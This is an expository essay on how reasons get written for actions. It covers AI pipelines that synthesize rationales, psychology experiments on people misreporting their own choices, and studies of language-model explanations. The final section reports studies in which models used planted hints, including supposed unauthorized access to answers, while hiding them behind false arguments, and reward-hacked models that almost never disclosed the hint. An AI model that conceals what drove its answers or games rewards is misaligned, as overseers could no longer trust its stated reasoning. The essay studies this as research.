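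*Customer-R1* (2025) used a filtered version of these records with 5,856 actions and 207 explanations. A language model wrote the missing explanations after seeing the page and the action, and *Customer-R1* describes the results as "plausible supervisory signals". The prompt in *Shop-R1* (2025) even supplies the reason for one action, stating that a shopper who closes the browser window didn't find any desired product. Some shoppers presumably leave for other reasons, such as a phone call, but a model that follows this prompt will never give those reasons.

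### Giving a model the right answer

Researchers who write reasons for human actions borrowed the technique from work on mathematics and question answering. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to improve a language model by training it on its own reasoning. The model wrote a rationale and then an answer for each question, and the researchers trained it on the rationales that ended in the right answer. They repeated this with the improved model, but progress eventually stalled because the model learned nothing from the questions it kept getting wrong.

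For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a rationale again, a step they called "rationalization". They then removed the hint and trained the model on the rationale as if it had been written without one. If the question is the context *c* and the answer is the action *a*, the model's first rationales come from *p*(*r* | *c*) and its hinted ones from *p*(*r* | *c*, *a*). Adding rationalization raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 68.8% to 72.5%, but made little difference on school mathematics problems (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it).

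Rationalization does less harm in mathematics than in a record of human behaviour, because in mathematics the aim is to teach a model to find right answers. A sound derivation is worth learning from even if its writer already knew the result. Mistakes are also easier to catch, at least in addition. When the model added long numbers, an error in its working was very likely to produce a wrong sum, which the researchers discarded. This check was somewhat weaker when the model had a hint, since it could copy the correct sum from the prompt regardless of its working.

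The filter works less well for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among five options will be right about 20% of the time. One question in the common-sense test asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The official answer is the train station. A model that had seen some hints during training wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, and concluded that the answer was the train station. The rationale supports a different answer, but a filter that checks only the answer would keep it.

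A conversation doesn't even have an official answer to check the reasoning against. A podcast host who asks a guest about her childhood may be curious, following a list of questions, or trying to put her at ease. Each is a sensible reason to ask, and a model could learn how to interview from any of them. But modeling this particular host requires his actual reason.

### Hiding the action and trying to recover it

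Recon, which Zhu and colleagues designed for conversations, begins with ordinary rationalization. A language model receives the conversation so far and the person's next remark, and writes the thoughts that might have led to that remark. The prompt calls for a first-person monologue that "must read as if the response has not been written yet". If the model succeeds, someone who reads only the monologue cannot tell that the model had been given the remark.

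Recon collects four such traces for each remark. It gives a model each trace and the conversation without the person's remark, and asks it to write what the person would say. Another language model compares the four attempts with the real remark and scores each from 0 to 1 on style, intent and values. Recon keeps the trace that led to the best-scoring attempt.

A trace could score well just by containing the remark. If a justice's supposed thoughts include the sentence "Does the statute cover hotels?", any model can recover the question. The prompt therefore forbids the trace from quoting or alluding to the remark.

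Zhu and colleagues also built a version that uses the score to train the model that writes the traces. For each remark, the model writes four traces, and training makes it more likely to write traces like those that scored higher than the others. The model that recovers the remark stays fixed, so the trace-writer can earn more only by writing more helpful text. To discourage copying, a further call to the judge checks whether the trace repeats the remark, allowing for minor paraphrases:

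reward = average score − 2 × (1 if the trace repeats the remark, otherwise 0)

The average score cannot exceed 1, so a trace that the judge catches copying earns at most −1, less than the least helpful trace that doesn't copy would earn.

A trace can still describe the remark in other words despite the penalty, and the prompt asks the monologue to arrive at what to say and how, as well as why. In an example from the British Parliament, the Prime Minister intends to attack the opposition in the trained model's trace, while in the plain rationalization he is defending himself. The trained model's trace led to a prediction closer to his real words. But saying that he meant to attack mostly describes the kind of remark he made, and doesn't explain why he attacked instead of answering the question.

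### How much the selection helped

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the selected traces helped predict new remarks by the same person. They studied eight people: the US Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and William Brennan, the British prime ministers Tony Blair and David Cameron, the podcast hosts Lex Fridman and Tim Ferriss, and two frequent commenters on a Reddit forum about personal disputes. For each person they had about 4,000 past remarks and held back up to 512 others for testing.

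To predict a remark, a program found eight past remarks that the person had made in similar contexts and showed them, with their traces, to a language model, which wrote the next remark. The program did this once with Recon's traces and once with plain rationalizations, keeping everything else the same. A judge then decided which prediction was closer to the person's actual remark. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that Recon won, so 50% means no difference.

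| Traces compared with plain rationalizations | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of four, Qwen3-8B, all eight people | 54.7% |
| The same comparison with an independent judge | 52.1% |
| Best of four, GPT-5-mini, all eight people | 53.5% |
| Best of four, GPT-5-mini, two human raters on 100 pairs | 60.7% |
| Trained with Recon's reward, Qwen3-4B, prime ministers only | 70.0% |
| Trained with Recon's reward, Llama-3.1-8B, prime ministers only | 56.4% |
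| Trained with Recon's reward, Qwen3-14B, prime ministers only | 52.6% |
| Trained with Recon's reward, Qwen3-8B, prime ministers only | 50.0% |
| Trained only to match the person's remarks, Qwen3-8B, all eight people | 38.4% |

The improvement from selection is small. With Qwen3-8B, about half of the 4,085 comparisons were ties. Recon's traces led to the better prediction in 28% of all comparisons and the worse one in 23%. Win rates ranged from 62.7% for Brennan to 47.6% for Fridman.

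Recon's win rate may also partly reflect the judge's biases, because the same Gemini model picked the traces and judged the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Gemini with a GPT model for the final judgments only, the win rate fell to 52.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.4% to 53.9%. Only the Supreme Court data, taken alone, still showed a clear advantage. The human raters favoured Recon more strongly, but each had at most 100 decided pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points or more. They agreed with each other on only 68% of the pairs.

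The 70.0% comes from one setting and the smallest of the four models Zhu and colleagues trained. They suggest that stronger models already write fairly good traces, which leaves less room for improvement. This doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B gained nothing when the larger Qwen3-14B gained a little. Qwen3-8B was also the model that recovered the remarks, and Zhu and colleagues think this may have made the scores of its four traces too similar to learn much from.

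The 38.4% is for a model that learned to write both the reasoning and the remark from the context alone, and was rewarded only for matching the person's real remark. For Scalia, its traces won 18.6% of decided comparisons. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning trained only to reproduce actions need not help a model predict other actions. A simpler cause may be that nothing in this training required the reasoning to make sense to another reader.

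### What a successful reconstruction shows

One control tested whether the traces contained anything specific to the person. In the Supreme Court data, Zhu and colleagues used one person's past remarks and traces to predict what another person would say. Recon's win rate fell to 49.0%, from 61.3% when the person was the same. So the selected traces seem to capture something individual, which could be the person's reasons or a habit such as asking short, sceptical questions. A trace that captured the habit would help to predict the next question even if it gave the wrong reason for the last one.

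For the justices, Zhu and colleagues also compared Recon with showing the model past remarks without any traces. Recon won 62.7% of the time, close to its 61.3% against plain rationalizations. The two figures come from separate comparisons, but they suggest that plain rationalizations did little to help the model predict these justices.

Scalia's actual thoughts are unknown, so Zhu and colleagues tested one of their assumptions on a model whose reasoning they had. GPT-5-mini read podcast conversations and wrote its reasoning followed by a remark. Qwen3-8B then tried to predict GPT-5-mini's remarks in new conversations, once with GPT-5-mini's own reasoning attached to the earlier remarks and once with rationalizations that Qwen3-8B had written for them. Excluding ties, the predictions made with GPT-5-mini's own reasoning won 56.4% of 307 comparisons, a difference unlikely to be due to chance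 (*p* = 0.015).

If GPT-5-mini's written reasoning reflects how it chose its remarks, this supports the idea that true reasoning helps prediction. But we can't conclude that Recon's traces are true from the fact that they help prediction, because false reasons can help too. For the justices, Recon's traces beat plain rationalizations by more than GPT-5-mini's own traces did in this test. The two tests involve different speakers, but it would be odd to conclude from this that Recon's account of Scalia is truer than GPT-5-mini's account of itself. A more direct test would apply Recon to GPT-5-mini's remarks and check whether it selects the traces closest to the ones GPT-5-mini wrote.

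Recon's score leaves out the prior, so selecting by it can distort even a good set of explanations. After Ben's first order of juice at the café, an ideal explainer would cite thirst 64% of the time, liking juice 25% and vitamins 11%. Suppose Recon collects four explanations from this explainer and keeps the one that most often leads to an order of juice. It will keep "he likes juice" 68% of the time, because that only has to appear once among the four, and thirst only 17% of the time, because all four explanations have to be thirst.

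The ideal explainer's proportions were right to begin with because it had already taken into account that people who like juice tend to order it. Recon's selection counted that fact again, which made the proportions wrong. With a real language model, selection might instead bring the proportions closer to the truth, for example if the model gives thirst as the reason far too often because it is easy to write. Researchers can't tell which way the error goes without knowing how often people have each reason, and they can't learn that from remarks in a transcript.

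Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a trace that succeeds in reconstruction may not be the person's true reasoning. They also point out that Recon still chooses among rationalizations, because a model that has seen the remark writes every candidate. Selection can discard weak candidates, but it can't add a reason the model never proposed. Trying more candidates did not help much. For the justices, the win rate was 56.8% with two candidates, 61.3% with four and 60.3% with eight.

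### Reasoning written before the model sees the choice

When a person chooses between two options, researchers can use rejection sampling instead of rationalization. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used records of which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Without seeing the choice, a language model reasoned about which answer the person might prefer, and the researchers kept the reasoning if its prediction was right.

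Ryan and colleagues call the reasoning at this stage "purely speculation" because the model knows nothing about the person. With two options, a random guess passes the filter half the time, so plenty of irrelevant reasoning gets through. They therefore repeated the process ten times on random subsets of a person's choices and kept the batch of reasoning that best predicted the person's other choices. The model then used this reasoning to write a short description of the person, called a persona.

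Some participants had written a sentence or two beforehand about what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues could check the personas against something other than the choices. Another language model judged whether a persona and a statement matched. With personas from the largest model tested, the judging model found a match 56.1% of the time when both belonged to the same person, and about 46% to 47% of the time when the statement came from someone else. This is modest evidence that the personas contained some truth about what people wanted, but it doesn't show why anyone made a particular choice.

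In the same dataset, personas alone did not improve prediction. The largest model predicted 54.4% of choices correctly with no information about the person and 53.8% with a persona. Showing it examples of the person's past choices, along with reasoning that had passed the filter, raised this to 57.8%. That reasoning had not been checked against people's own statements, which had given the personas some support.

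*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also hides the action from the model that writes the reasons, but the actions are open-ended replies. The model reads a post and a user's profile, then describes the user's likely beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. A judge that can see the user's real reply scores how well each description fits it, and training rewards the descriptions that score higher, so the reply influences the result only through the score.

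On a benchmark of six datasets, this model's replies averaged 13.2 out of 100 for agreement with the real replies. A model that wrote reasoning but was rewarded only for its replies averaged 10.4. A model trained on real replies with invented thoughts averaged 8.6, which was higher than a model trained on the replies alone (6.5) but slightly lower than the starting model (9.5). Adding rationalizations to the training data can therefore help, as Lu and colleagues found with shopping records, and still leave the model worse than it was before training.

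Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write a reply to a Reddit post and then rate how similar three models' replies were to their own. Of these participants, 41.4% rated HumanLM's reply the most similar, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. Because the ratings compared replies, they don't show whether HumanLM had described anyone's goals or feelings correctly.

The judge has a similar limitation, because it can only check a state of mind against what the reply reveals. Wu and colleagues observe that someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. A judge given only this remark has no evidence that the speaker values honesty, and might well give that description a low score even though it is true.

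### Reasons for a random draw

Researchers sometimes know exactly how an action came about because they set up the process themselves. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Each agent wrote an answer followed by a one-sentence reason, but Magistrali and Shani chose its action separately, by drawing at random according to the probability the model had given each option. An agent could therefore write a reason for escalating an alert and then dismiss it.

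In the runs where agents could see each other's reasons, this kind of mismatch occurred in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. Magistrali and Shani discarded the mismatched reason and asked the model for a new one to fit the action. They obtained a replacement for 11.0% of all decisions, and the agent gave no reason for the other 16.2% with a mismatch. They call the replacements "post hoc justifications".

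The model wrote each replacement reason after the draw, so the replacement could not have influenced the decision it explained. The reasons that already matched did not influence the draw either, because the draw used probabilities taken just before the model wrote its answer, when it had not yet written any reason. Those reasons may still describe what made the drawn option likely. This is harder to believe of a replacement, because the model had just given a reason for the opposite choice.

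The other agents saw both kinds of reason in the same form, and the reasons they saw affected their later decisions. In one scenario, Magistrali and Shani planted three agents that always argued for dismissal. These raised the other agents' average probability of dismissal by 21 percentage points when the other agents' reasons were hidden, but did not raise it when those reasons were visible. The visible reasons included the replacements, but the experiment cannot show how much the replacements contributed to the effect.

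## Experiments on people explaining their own choices

Psychologists can change one detail of a situation, measure how much it affects what people do, and then ask those people for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many such experiments and added several of their own. In the best-known one, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

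The researchers suggest that shoppers look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen most of it. Suppose a shopper did this, and when she reached the last pair, she chose it because she believed its knit was finer. Her belief was false, but on Davidson's account a false belief can still be part of the reason someone acted. The pair's position would explain why she believed this. "The knit is finer" may therefore be her real reason, even though it leaves out the cause that interests a psychologist.

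In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

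If the frequency rose from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been correct. The experiment shows that the explanations as a whole left out a cause, but not which students' explanations were wrong.

People also cited causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Only some copies included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked the description predicted that it would have increased the impact for them too.

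### The same answers from people who weren't there

That last group could not have been remembering how the description affected them, since they hadn't read it when they rated the passage. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made a fuller comparison of this kind. They asked women to read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. Five details varied between readers. The file might or might not say that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and the reader might or might not expect to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how much each of the five details had influenced each rating.

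The researchers measured the real effect of each detail by comparing the average ratings with and without it. They also asked observers who had not seen a file general questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, 0 when they have no such relation, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

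| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

For three of the four ratings, the readers had almost no idea what had influenced them. Those errors alone would prove little, since people could introspect but do it inaccurately. The observers' answers are more important because they also change how we should interpret the readers' success on the fourth rating, intelligence. The readers described the influences on that rating almost perfectly, but the observers did just as well (0.98) without having rated anyone. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so a reader could give the right answer without remembering how she had reached her rating.

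Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even a correct explanation shows that people are aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has just a general description of the situation and the response. Such an observer knows something about the context *c* and the action *a* but has no access to the latent reasoning *r*. If the person who acted does no better, there is no evidence that *r* contributed to the explanation.

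Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their own choices by consulting common beliefs about causes. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have only asked himself why people enjoy parties. They suggest that his only use of private information might be a quick check that his worst enemies weren't there.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) questions this inference, arguing that similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own thinking. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, one may look out of the window to see whether it is raining while the other reads the forecast. This is a good objection to the result for intelligence, where both groups were right. It works less well for liking, where both groups made the same mistakes, because shared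 mistakes are better grounds for suspecting a common source than shared correct answers.

The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only five details, so a different choice of details could have changed it a lot. They also compare averages, which can hide individual readers who knew that the spilled coffee had put them off. When critics reanalysed the data with other statistical methods, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

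Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several limitations. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some of the shoppers may have denied that position mattered to avoid looking silly. None of the experiments shows that people could never report such influences, for example if someone interrupted them mid-decision and told them to pay attention to it.

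### Reasons for choices the speaker didn't make

To show that a particular person's explanation is false, a researcher needs to know what caused the action. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux came close to knowing this in the 1970s with a patient known as P.S. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons had cut his corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half sees what is on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half produces speech. The researchers could show a picture to only one half of P.S.'s brain by flashing it to one side of the point he was looking at.

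Researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half of a split-brain patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to point to related pictures on the table. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half could see the shovel and the hand pointing to it, but had no information about the snow.

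Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain and argues that everyone has one. The case shows that a person can fluently explain an action without knowing its cause or realizing that they don't know it, but it can't show how often this happens to other people. The surgery had cut the main route by which information about the snow would have reached the half of the brain that speaks. That route is open in an intact brain, so the speaker may not have to guess. Split-brain patients are also rare, and years of severe epilepsy may have changed how their brains work.

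A card trick produced similar explanations from people with intact brains. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On six trials, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the participants why they had chosen it. On three of these six, he used a hidden duplicate to give them the face they had rejected.

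Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The total was no more than 26% when Johansson and colleagues counted everything participants said in interviews afterwards. The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) tested it with jam and tea instead of faces, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

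Raters who didn't know which faces had been swapped then compared the two sets of reasons. They found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the reasons were, and the two sets were about equally long. People questioned their own motives slightly more often after a swap, but in only 5% of cases. Some explanations were plainly false because they mentioned a feature only the rejected face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations described the face the participant had originally chosen. One participant praised a woman's smile while looking at a photograph of a solemn woman.

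Johansson and colleagues consider a radical reading of this, that people also make up most of their reasons for real choices. The similarity of the two sets of explanations doesn't establish that, because a man who did choose a woman for her dark hair would say so in much the same words as a man who made the reason up. But it does mean a listener can't tell from an explanation's tone, detail or confidence whether it was made up.

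### Noticing the swap and keeping quiet

All this assumes that people who accepted the wrong photograph had failed to notice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a computerized version of the task. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped the chosen picture on eight trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the swaps and gave everyone a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants correctly identified about five-sixths of the swaps they had not pointed out earlier.

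Ten of the participants had not mentioned any swaps during the experiment, but afterwards they identified nearly seven of the eight on average. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were shown. They gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so they did rationalize, but they seem to have been playing along rather than deceiving themselves.

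The original experiment may have missed participants who noticed a swap but kept quiet to be polite. After the debriefing, Johansson and colleagues let participants look through the photographs for swaps only if they first said they had noticed something. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of manipulations at the time, but more than half when researchers asked them later.

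Grassi and colleagues doubt that choice blindness is a general phenomenon, but their second experiment gives less support for this. It used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in 2005, and its 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so participants may also have noticed some of the other 71% and then forgotten them. The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more after swaps, including those that participants neither mentioned nor remembered. The participants may have noticed these swaps, or their brains may have registered a mismatch without their ever being aware of it.

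People handed a physical photograph by an experimenter were also much less likely to object than people looking at a screen. They may have found it harder to believe that the card had changed, or to accuse the person across the table. Choice blindness probably occurs, especially with unfamiliar faces and choices that don't matter much, but the 2005 figures likely overstate it.

### Asking during the task

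In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied more broadly to the 1977 article. They think that whether people can report their thoughts depends on what was in short-term memory, which holds the information a person is paying attention to. People who think aloud while they work can put this information into words as it comes. A few seconds later it may be gone, and if asked about it, they have to search long-term memory, where they may find only fragments. If they are asked about something they never paid attention to, they have nothing to retrieve and have to work out an answer.

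Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated the rule they were following on each trial. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. An earlier version had seemed to show that people's behaviour could differ from the rules they stated, but its rules turned out to be ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards.

A 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier is the best case for comparing the two views. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and participants had to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who said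 they reached the solution in several steps did mention it. Those who didn't mention it said the idea had come all at once, which suggests that the hint passed through their attention too briefly to leave a memory.

However, Maier also showed some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, a swinging cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped. The real cause's brief stay in short-term memory can explain why they forgot it, but not why they so readily named another. Nisbett and Wilson's theory explains this better, since a weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a swinging cord does.

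Many of the questions in the 1977 article also asked for something people could not have remembered. A student who has memorized "ocean–moon" can't remember how she would have answered without it. The researchers found the effect of the words by comparing two groups of students, a comparison no student could make. Ericsson and Simon are right that this doesn't discredit reports of what people were thinking. Their defence applies much less well to questions about causes, such as "Why did you say Tide?", because they accept that people often can't retrieve their motives directly.

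The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach. They describe an acquaintance who recalled his mother's maiden name and said he knew exactly how. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He reported this step correctly, but did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

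### Comparing what people say with how they choose

Changing one detail can show whether people overlook it, but not how well they know the other influences on their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to measure all the main influences on a person's choices at once. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had given to each attribute.

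To check these reports, the researchers estimated the weights from the choices. In the simplest model, a person gives each home a value by multiplying its score *x* on each attribute by a weight *w* and adding up the results:

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

Someone who keeps choosing the larger home even when its kitchen is worse must give size more weight than the kitchen. With 100 choices, a computer can find the weights that best fit the whole pattern. Only about 40% of participants seemed to choose by weighing attributes this way. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, so the researchers also fitted models of these shortcuts and asked people which ones they had used.

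The correlation between a participant's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly reported their whole method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Some of this accuracy came from people who used only one attribute and so only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The scientists' average guess was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

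Nisbett and Wilson would not have accepted these figures as evidence of self-knowledge without a comparison with observers. Morris and colleagues made that comparison, and gave their observers more help than observers had in the 1970s. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights and method more accurately. The participants received no such bonus but were still more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 standard, this is evidence that the participants knew something about their choices that an outsider could not work out.

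The fitted weights are a better standard of truth than an observer's opinion, but they are still inferred from behaviour. They can only be right if the person used one of the methods on the researchers' list. The procedure recovered the right weights for simulated people who used these methods, but this doesn't show that real people used them. The weights also summarize 100 choices and may not describe any single one. They don't explain why an attribute mattered either. A high weight on light traffic fits both someone who wants quiet and someone who worries about a child crossing the road.

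Participants may also have known their weights without observing themselves choose. A person who has hated noisy streets for years can report a high weight on light traffic before seeing any homes. Morris and colleagues found that observers similar to the participant in age, background and so on did no better than other observers, so participants were less likely to be relying on beliefs common among people like them. But they could still have been relying on what they knew about their own tastes. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson proposed controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they make the choices as well as after.

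Finally, the task made reporting easier than it usually is. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The questionnaire then listed the nine attributes, so participants could see the likely causes and only had to say how much each had influenced their choices. It did not ask about other influences, such as a home's position on the screen.

### Learning from a made-up reason

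In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that when people invent reasons for their actions and come to believe them, they can learn something. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or imitation rather than from weighing beliefs and desires. Such actions may still contain useful information, since habits form through experience and customs often survive because they work. When people work out what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they can use that information to plan.

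Suppose a man always crosses the street before he reaches a certain bar. He formed the habit after several unpleasant encounters that he has since forgotten. When a friend asks why, he says the bar attracts violent people. This belief did not make him cross, so his explanation is false. But the belief is probably true, and he can now use it to warn a visitor or decide where to rent a flat. Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" for this reason.

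*Rationalization is rational* connects this with inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour. People who rationalize make this inference about themselves, and it works only if the action was sensible. The stocking shopper who decides that the right-hand pair must have a finer knit has based this belief on a choice that contained no information about knit, and she might pay more for that brand next time.

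Cushman's argument depends on rationalization producing true beliefs and useful desires often enough to outweigh its errors. People's readiness to rationalize suggests that it has some benefit, but doesn't show that the benefit is accuracy. Thomas and Sarnecka argue that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. For example, a tenant who has signed a long lease may be better off believing that the flat is perfect than continuing to look at others.

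Cushman's account also has little direct evidence for or against it. If he is right, people who are kept from rationalizing their actions should plan worse afterwards, and people who practise rationalizing should plan better. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions the evidence for the phenomenon that Cushman is trying to explain. The findings on unreported swaps add to this doubt, because a participant who knowingly makes up a reason for the wrong photograph need not come to believe it.

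### When people report well

The time between an action and being asked to explain it matters to both sides of the 1977 dispute. A person asked within seconds may at least remember what could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget the details of the occasion and fill the gaps with what usually causes such actions.

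How well people explain a choice also depends on the kind of process they are asked about. They can often report a step they took deliberately, such as ruling out every home on a busy road. They are bad at reporting what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the effect of the order in which they saw the options or of a contrast with the previous one. They also tend to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. For example, someone may sense that a new colleague dislikes them because the colleague never smiles, but attribute the impression to a harmless remark.

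Formal training can help people explain how they make judgements. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers describe the weights they give to different pieces of evidence with at least some accuracy, perhaps because teachers told them what weights to use. If so, they could have given the same answers before seeing a patient or a share price. Their reports would help others predict their judgements, but would not show that they had observed themselves making those judgements.

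The true cause also has to be one that people would think of. Nisbett and Wilson describe insomniacs who blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours. Suggesting the right cause doesn't always help. The stocking shoppers dismissed position as a reason even when asked about it. People may also accept a wrong cause that someone suggests. In another of the 1977 experiments, students watched a film while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but when the experimenter apologized and asked about it, 55% said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

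## Experiments that change a model's answer and read its explanation

Researchers can test a language model with an experiment much like the one with the nylon stockings. They ask a question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer changes to C, they check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

Turpin and three colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In some prompts, somebody suggested an answer. In others, the right answer to every worked example was option A, which was irrelevant to the new question. The models' answers shifted towards the cued option, but their explanations didn't mention the cue. In a post about the study, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin writes that clear cases of this are very easy to find.

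Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a model answering a medical exam question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases the risk of cancer. A hint in the prompt marks fish as the answer. The model writes a long argument that fish increases the risk and never mentions the hint. Someone who read only the argument would think the model was mistaken about nutrition.

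Models have a large advantage over people as subjects. A person remembers having answered a question, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups. A model can start afresh each time, so researchers can ask it the same question hundreds of times with and without the hint. Still, as with the students who named Tide, the model would have given some of the hinted answers without the hint, and researchers can't tell which ones from the answers alone.

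### Anthropic's hint study

Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions with several kinds of hint. In one, a Stanford professor favoured an option. In another, a block of made-up metadata listed the answer. In a third, the model was told that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. The researchers counted a hint as used when the model gave a different answer without it and switched to the hinted option with it. They adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

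When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the figures were 41% and 19%.

The explanations that left out the hint were also substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. One would expect rationalizations to be longer, since arguing for a wrong answer takes more space than writing "the professor says C". But Anthropic also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Harder questions probably need longer reasoning anyway, which could explain at least part of the difference in length.

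Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would include more of its real reasons there. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. This is an artificial case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the task was meant to test. The models learned to choose the hinted answer on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

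The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer, as in the example about fish. In one published case, though, the model reasoned to the right answer and then switched to the hinted one without giving any argument. A careful reader could spot that switch without knowing about the hint. The training rewarded only the final answer, so it did not encourage the model to mention why it had switched.

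### What newer models disclose

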